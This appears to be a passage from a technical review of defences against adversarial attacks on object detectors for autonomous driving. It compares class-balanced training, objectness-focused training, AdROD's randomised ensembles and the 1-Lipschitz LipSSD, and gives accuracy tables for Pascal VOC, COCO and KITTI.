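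Chen and colleagues trained SSD on images generated with their class-balanced attack, which gives every class in an image equal weight. This is often called class-wise training, but it treats car and bus as no more closely related than car and sofa.

The defence made detection on clean images much less accurate. On Pascal VOC, mAP on clean images fell from 75.2% to 51.3%, while mAP under the class-balanced attack rose from 0.6% to 19.9%. On COCO, clean mAP fell from 45.1% to 23.7% and attacked mAP rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Most of the improvement comes from adversarial training itself, since a version that limited the loss of each object but didn't balance the classes reached 20.3% on Pascal VOC and 7.4% on COCO.

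Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes in a typical image. There is little to balance in a Pascal VOC image with one or two classes, and more in a crowded COCO scene. Street scenes are closer to COCO in this respect.

Balancing is meant to help the rarer classes, but on the Pascal VOC vehicle classes it did nearly the opposite. The table gives average precision under the class-balanced attack.

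| Class | Undefended | Trained without balancing | Trained with balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 9.2% | 42.5% | 43.5% |
| bus | 0.1% | 27.8% | 26.6% |
| bicycle | 0.1% | 35.7% | 33.8% |
| motorbike | 0.2% | 27.7% | 26.5% |
| train | 0.1% | 25.9% | 24.8% |
| aeroplane | 0.2% | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| boat | 0.0% | 12.6% | 11.6% |

Only car, the most common of these classes, did better with balancing. The differences are at most two points and could come from a single training run, but nothing in them suggests that balancing protects the rarer vehicles.

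Training and testing used the same bound of 8/255 and mostly the same ten-step attacks. The results therefore show how the detectors handle attacks like those they trained on, but not how they would handle attacks that use a group loss like the one Hoory and colleagues used.

### Protecting objectness

Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, protected the objectness score, which all classes share. For each training image, they computed three one-step attacks on YOLOv4, one each from the losses for objectness, box position and class labels. They kept the attack that raised the detector's total loss most and trained on the attacked image together with the clean one.

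The tests used KITTI and COCO images with eight traffic classes, including car, bus and truck. The attack took ten steps against the objectness loss, with a bound of 4 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The ordinary detector's mAP without an attack was 80.1% on KITTI and 66.1% on COCO traffic.

| Attacks used in training | KITTI, attacked mAP | COCO traffic, attacked mAP |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28.4% | 22.2% |
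| on the total loss | 39.7% | 34.6% |
| on class labels only | 39.3% | 31.7% |
| on objectness only | 49.4% | 33.3% |
| strongest of the three | 42.3% | 34.8% |

Training on objectness attacks alone worked best on KITTI, where it beat ordinary adversarial training on the total loss by nearly 10 points. On COCO traffic it did slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training, which the full method beat by only 0.2 points. COCO traffic is more relevant to class groups, because a KITTI detector can't confuse a car with a bus. The comparison reports only accuracy under attack, so it doesn't show how the training affected accuracy on clean images.

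An objectness defence could in principle stop an attack from making a whole group of classes vanish, since lowering objectness hides a car, a bus and a truck in the same way. But the attack in this test increased the objectness loss whether by raising or lowering objectness, and the example images show it filling scenes with false boxes. Much of the improvement may therefore come from fewer false boxes rather than fewer missed vehicles.

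The test also provides little evidence about resistance to mislabelling. Choi and Tian's attack on the class-label loss lowered mAP by only 2.6 points on KITTI and 0.8 on COCO traffic. Mislabelling attacks such as the one in TOG have done far more damage to similar detectors, so this one was probably weak. A detector that withstands it could still be easy to trick into labelling a car as a truck.

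### Does training on one class protect the others?

Perturbing the whole image during training takes a lot of compute and doesn't match the patches that a vehicle would encounter. Training on patches avoids both problems but requires choosing which objects carry them. The August 2026 paper *AdROD* compares its own defence with detectors trained on patched people and on patched stop signs. In both cases, mAP on clean COCO images fell only slightly, from 56.2% to 53.9%, but the paper reports that such training generalises poorly to threats it didn't cover.

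ACTIVE's camouflage, optimised on cars, also lowered detection of trucks and buses, which suggests that the three classes share weaknesses. Training a detector on patched cars might therefore also protect buses and trucks. Testing this would require training one detector on patched cars and measuring how well it detects patched buses, patched trucks and, as a control, patched people.

AdROD trains only on clean images and defends the detector by making it unpredictable. For every frame, it generates several slightly different detectors from random numbers and shuffles the pixels within small blocks differently for each one. A patch that fools one detector is less likely to fool the rest. A stop-sign attack succeeded on 72.8% of frames against the undefended detector and 19.5% against the detector with both kinds of randomness. With both, mAP on clean images was only 42.4%, but a more careful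 way of merging the results brought it back to 54.1%.

The paper assumes that a strong attacker may know everything about AdROD except the random numbers drawn while the vehicle is driving. This is the right attacker to consider, because a defence that relies on a secret design fails once the design leaks.

AdROD could still miss within-group errors. It looks for attacked objects by checking whether the generated detectors disagree about objectness. In the invented car example, the attack changes the label to truck but leaves objectness at 0.9, so the generated detectors might not disagree. When the original detector and the generated ones give the same object different labels, AdROD keeps the generated detectors' label if it has higher confidence and otherwise keeps both. If it keeps both, the planner could receive a car and a truck in the same place.

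Running ten detectors on every frame is also slow, at 5.4 frames per second on a small in-vehicle computer. A faster mode reaches 68.7 frames per second by starting the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. If an attack changes a car's label to "truck", the object hasn't disappeared, so the faster mode might never start the extra detectors unless the tracker also compares labels.

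### What a structured defence has to beat

Two other defences from 2026 set a high standard without using class groups. One uses spectral decomposition, which separates an image into coarse and fine patterns, to protect against patches. It clearly improved RF-DETR's detection of people in the test from the first section. However, the patch was the same with and without the defence, so the test doesn't show how well the defence would work against a patch optimised with the defence in place.

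The other is LipSSD. Lébé and colleagues tested it using attacks with full access to its weights and 40 to 100 steps each. Its defence is part of the network, so these attacks took it into account. The DAG attack barely affected LipSSD in the KITTI test from the first section.

LipSSD limits how much a layer can magnify a change in its input. A layer is 1-Lipschitz if changing its input by a Euclidean distance ε changes its output by at most ε. A chain of such layers has the same property, so a small perturbation can't grow before it reaches the class scores. Lébé and colleagues made nearly all of SSD's layers 1-Lipschitz but left the part that predicts box positions unconstrained. One setting in the training loss controls the balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

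This design may protect against cross-group errors without using the groups. In a fully 1-Lipschitz network, a perturbation of length ε can change the gap between two raw scores by at most √2 × ε. The raw scores in the car box are 5.0 for car, 3.7 for truck and 1.4 for person.

| Change of label | Gap in raw scores | Smallest perturbation that could close it |
|---|---|---|
| car to truck | 1.3 | 0.92 |
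| car to person | 3.6 | 2.55 |

A training process that gives unrelated classes lower scores is enough to make the person label harder to reach, even if the model has no class tree. In LipSSD itself, one pooling layer can triple the size of a change, which would cut these distances to a third. The calculation also doesn't certify the detector's robustness, because it leaves out box positions and non-maximum suppression.

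Limiting the layers also helps when the detector is trained on attacks. On Pascal VOC, an adversarially trained LipSSD scored up to 15 points higher than an adversarially trained SSD on attacks that neither had seen in training. This gain is larger than any from class structure in the classifier experiments, but the models and attacks differ too much to compare the results directly. A fairer test would add a coarse classifier or coarse-to-fine training to the same SSD, attack every version with a group loss and report the group success rate.

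LipSSD's constraints rule out starting from standard pretrained weights, and the detector was much less accurate than the ordinary SSD on clean Pascal VOC images. Nobody has yet settled how to constrain the attention layers in transformers, so the method doesn't extend to detectors such as DETR and DINO.
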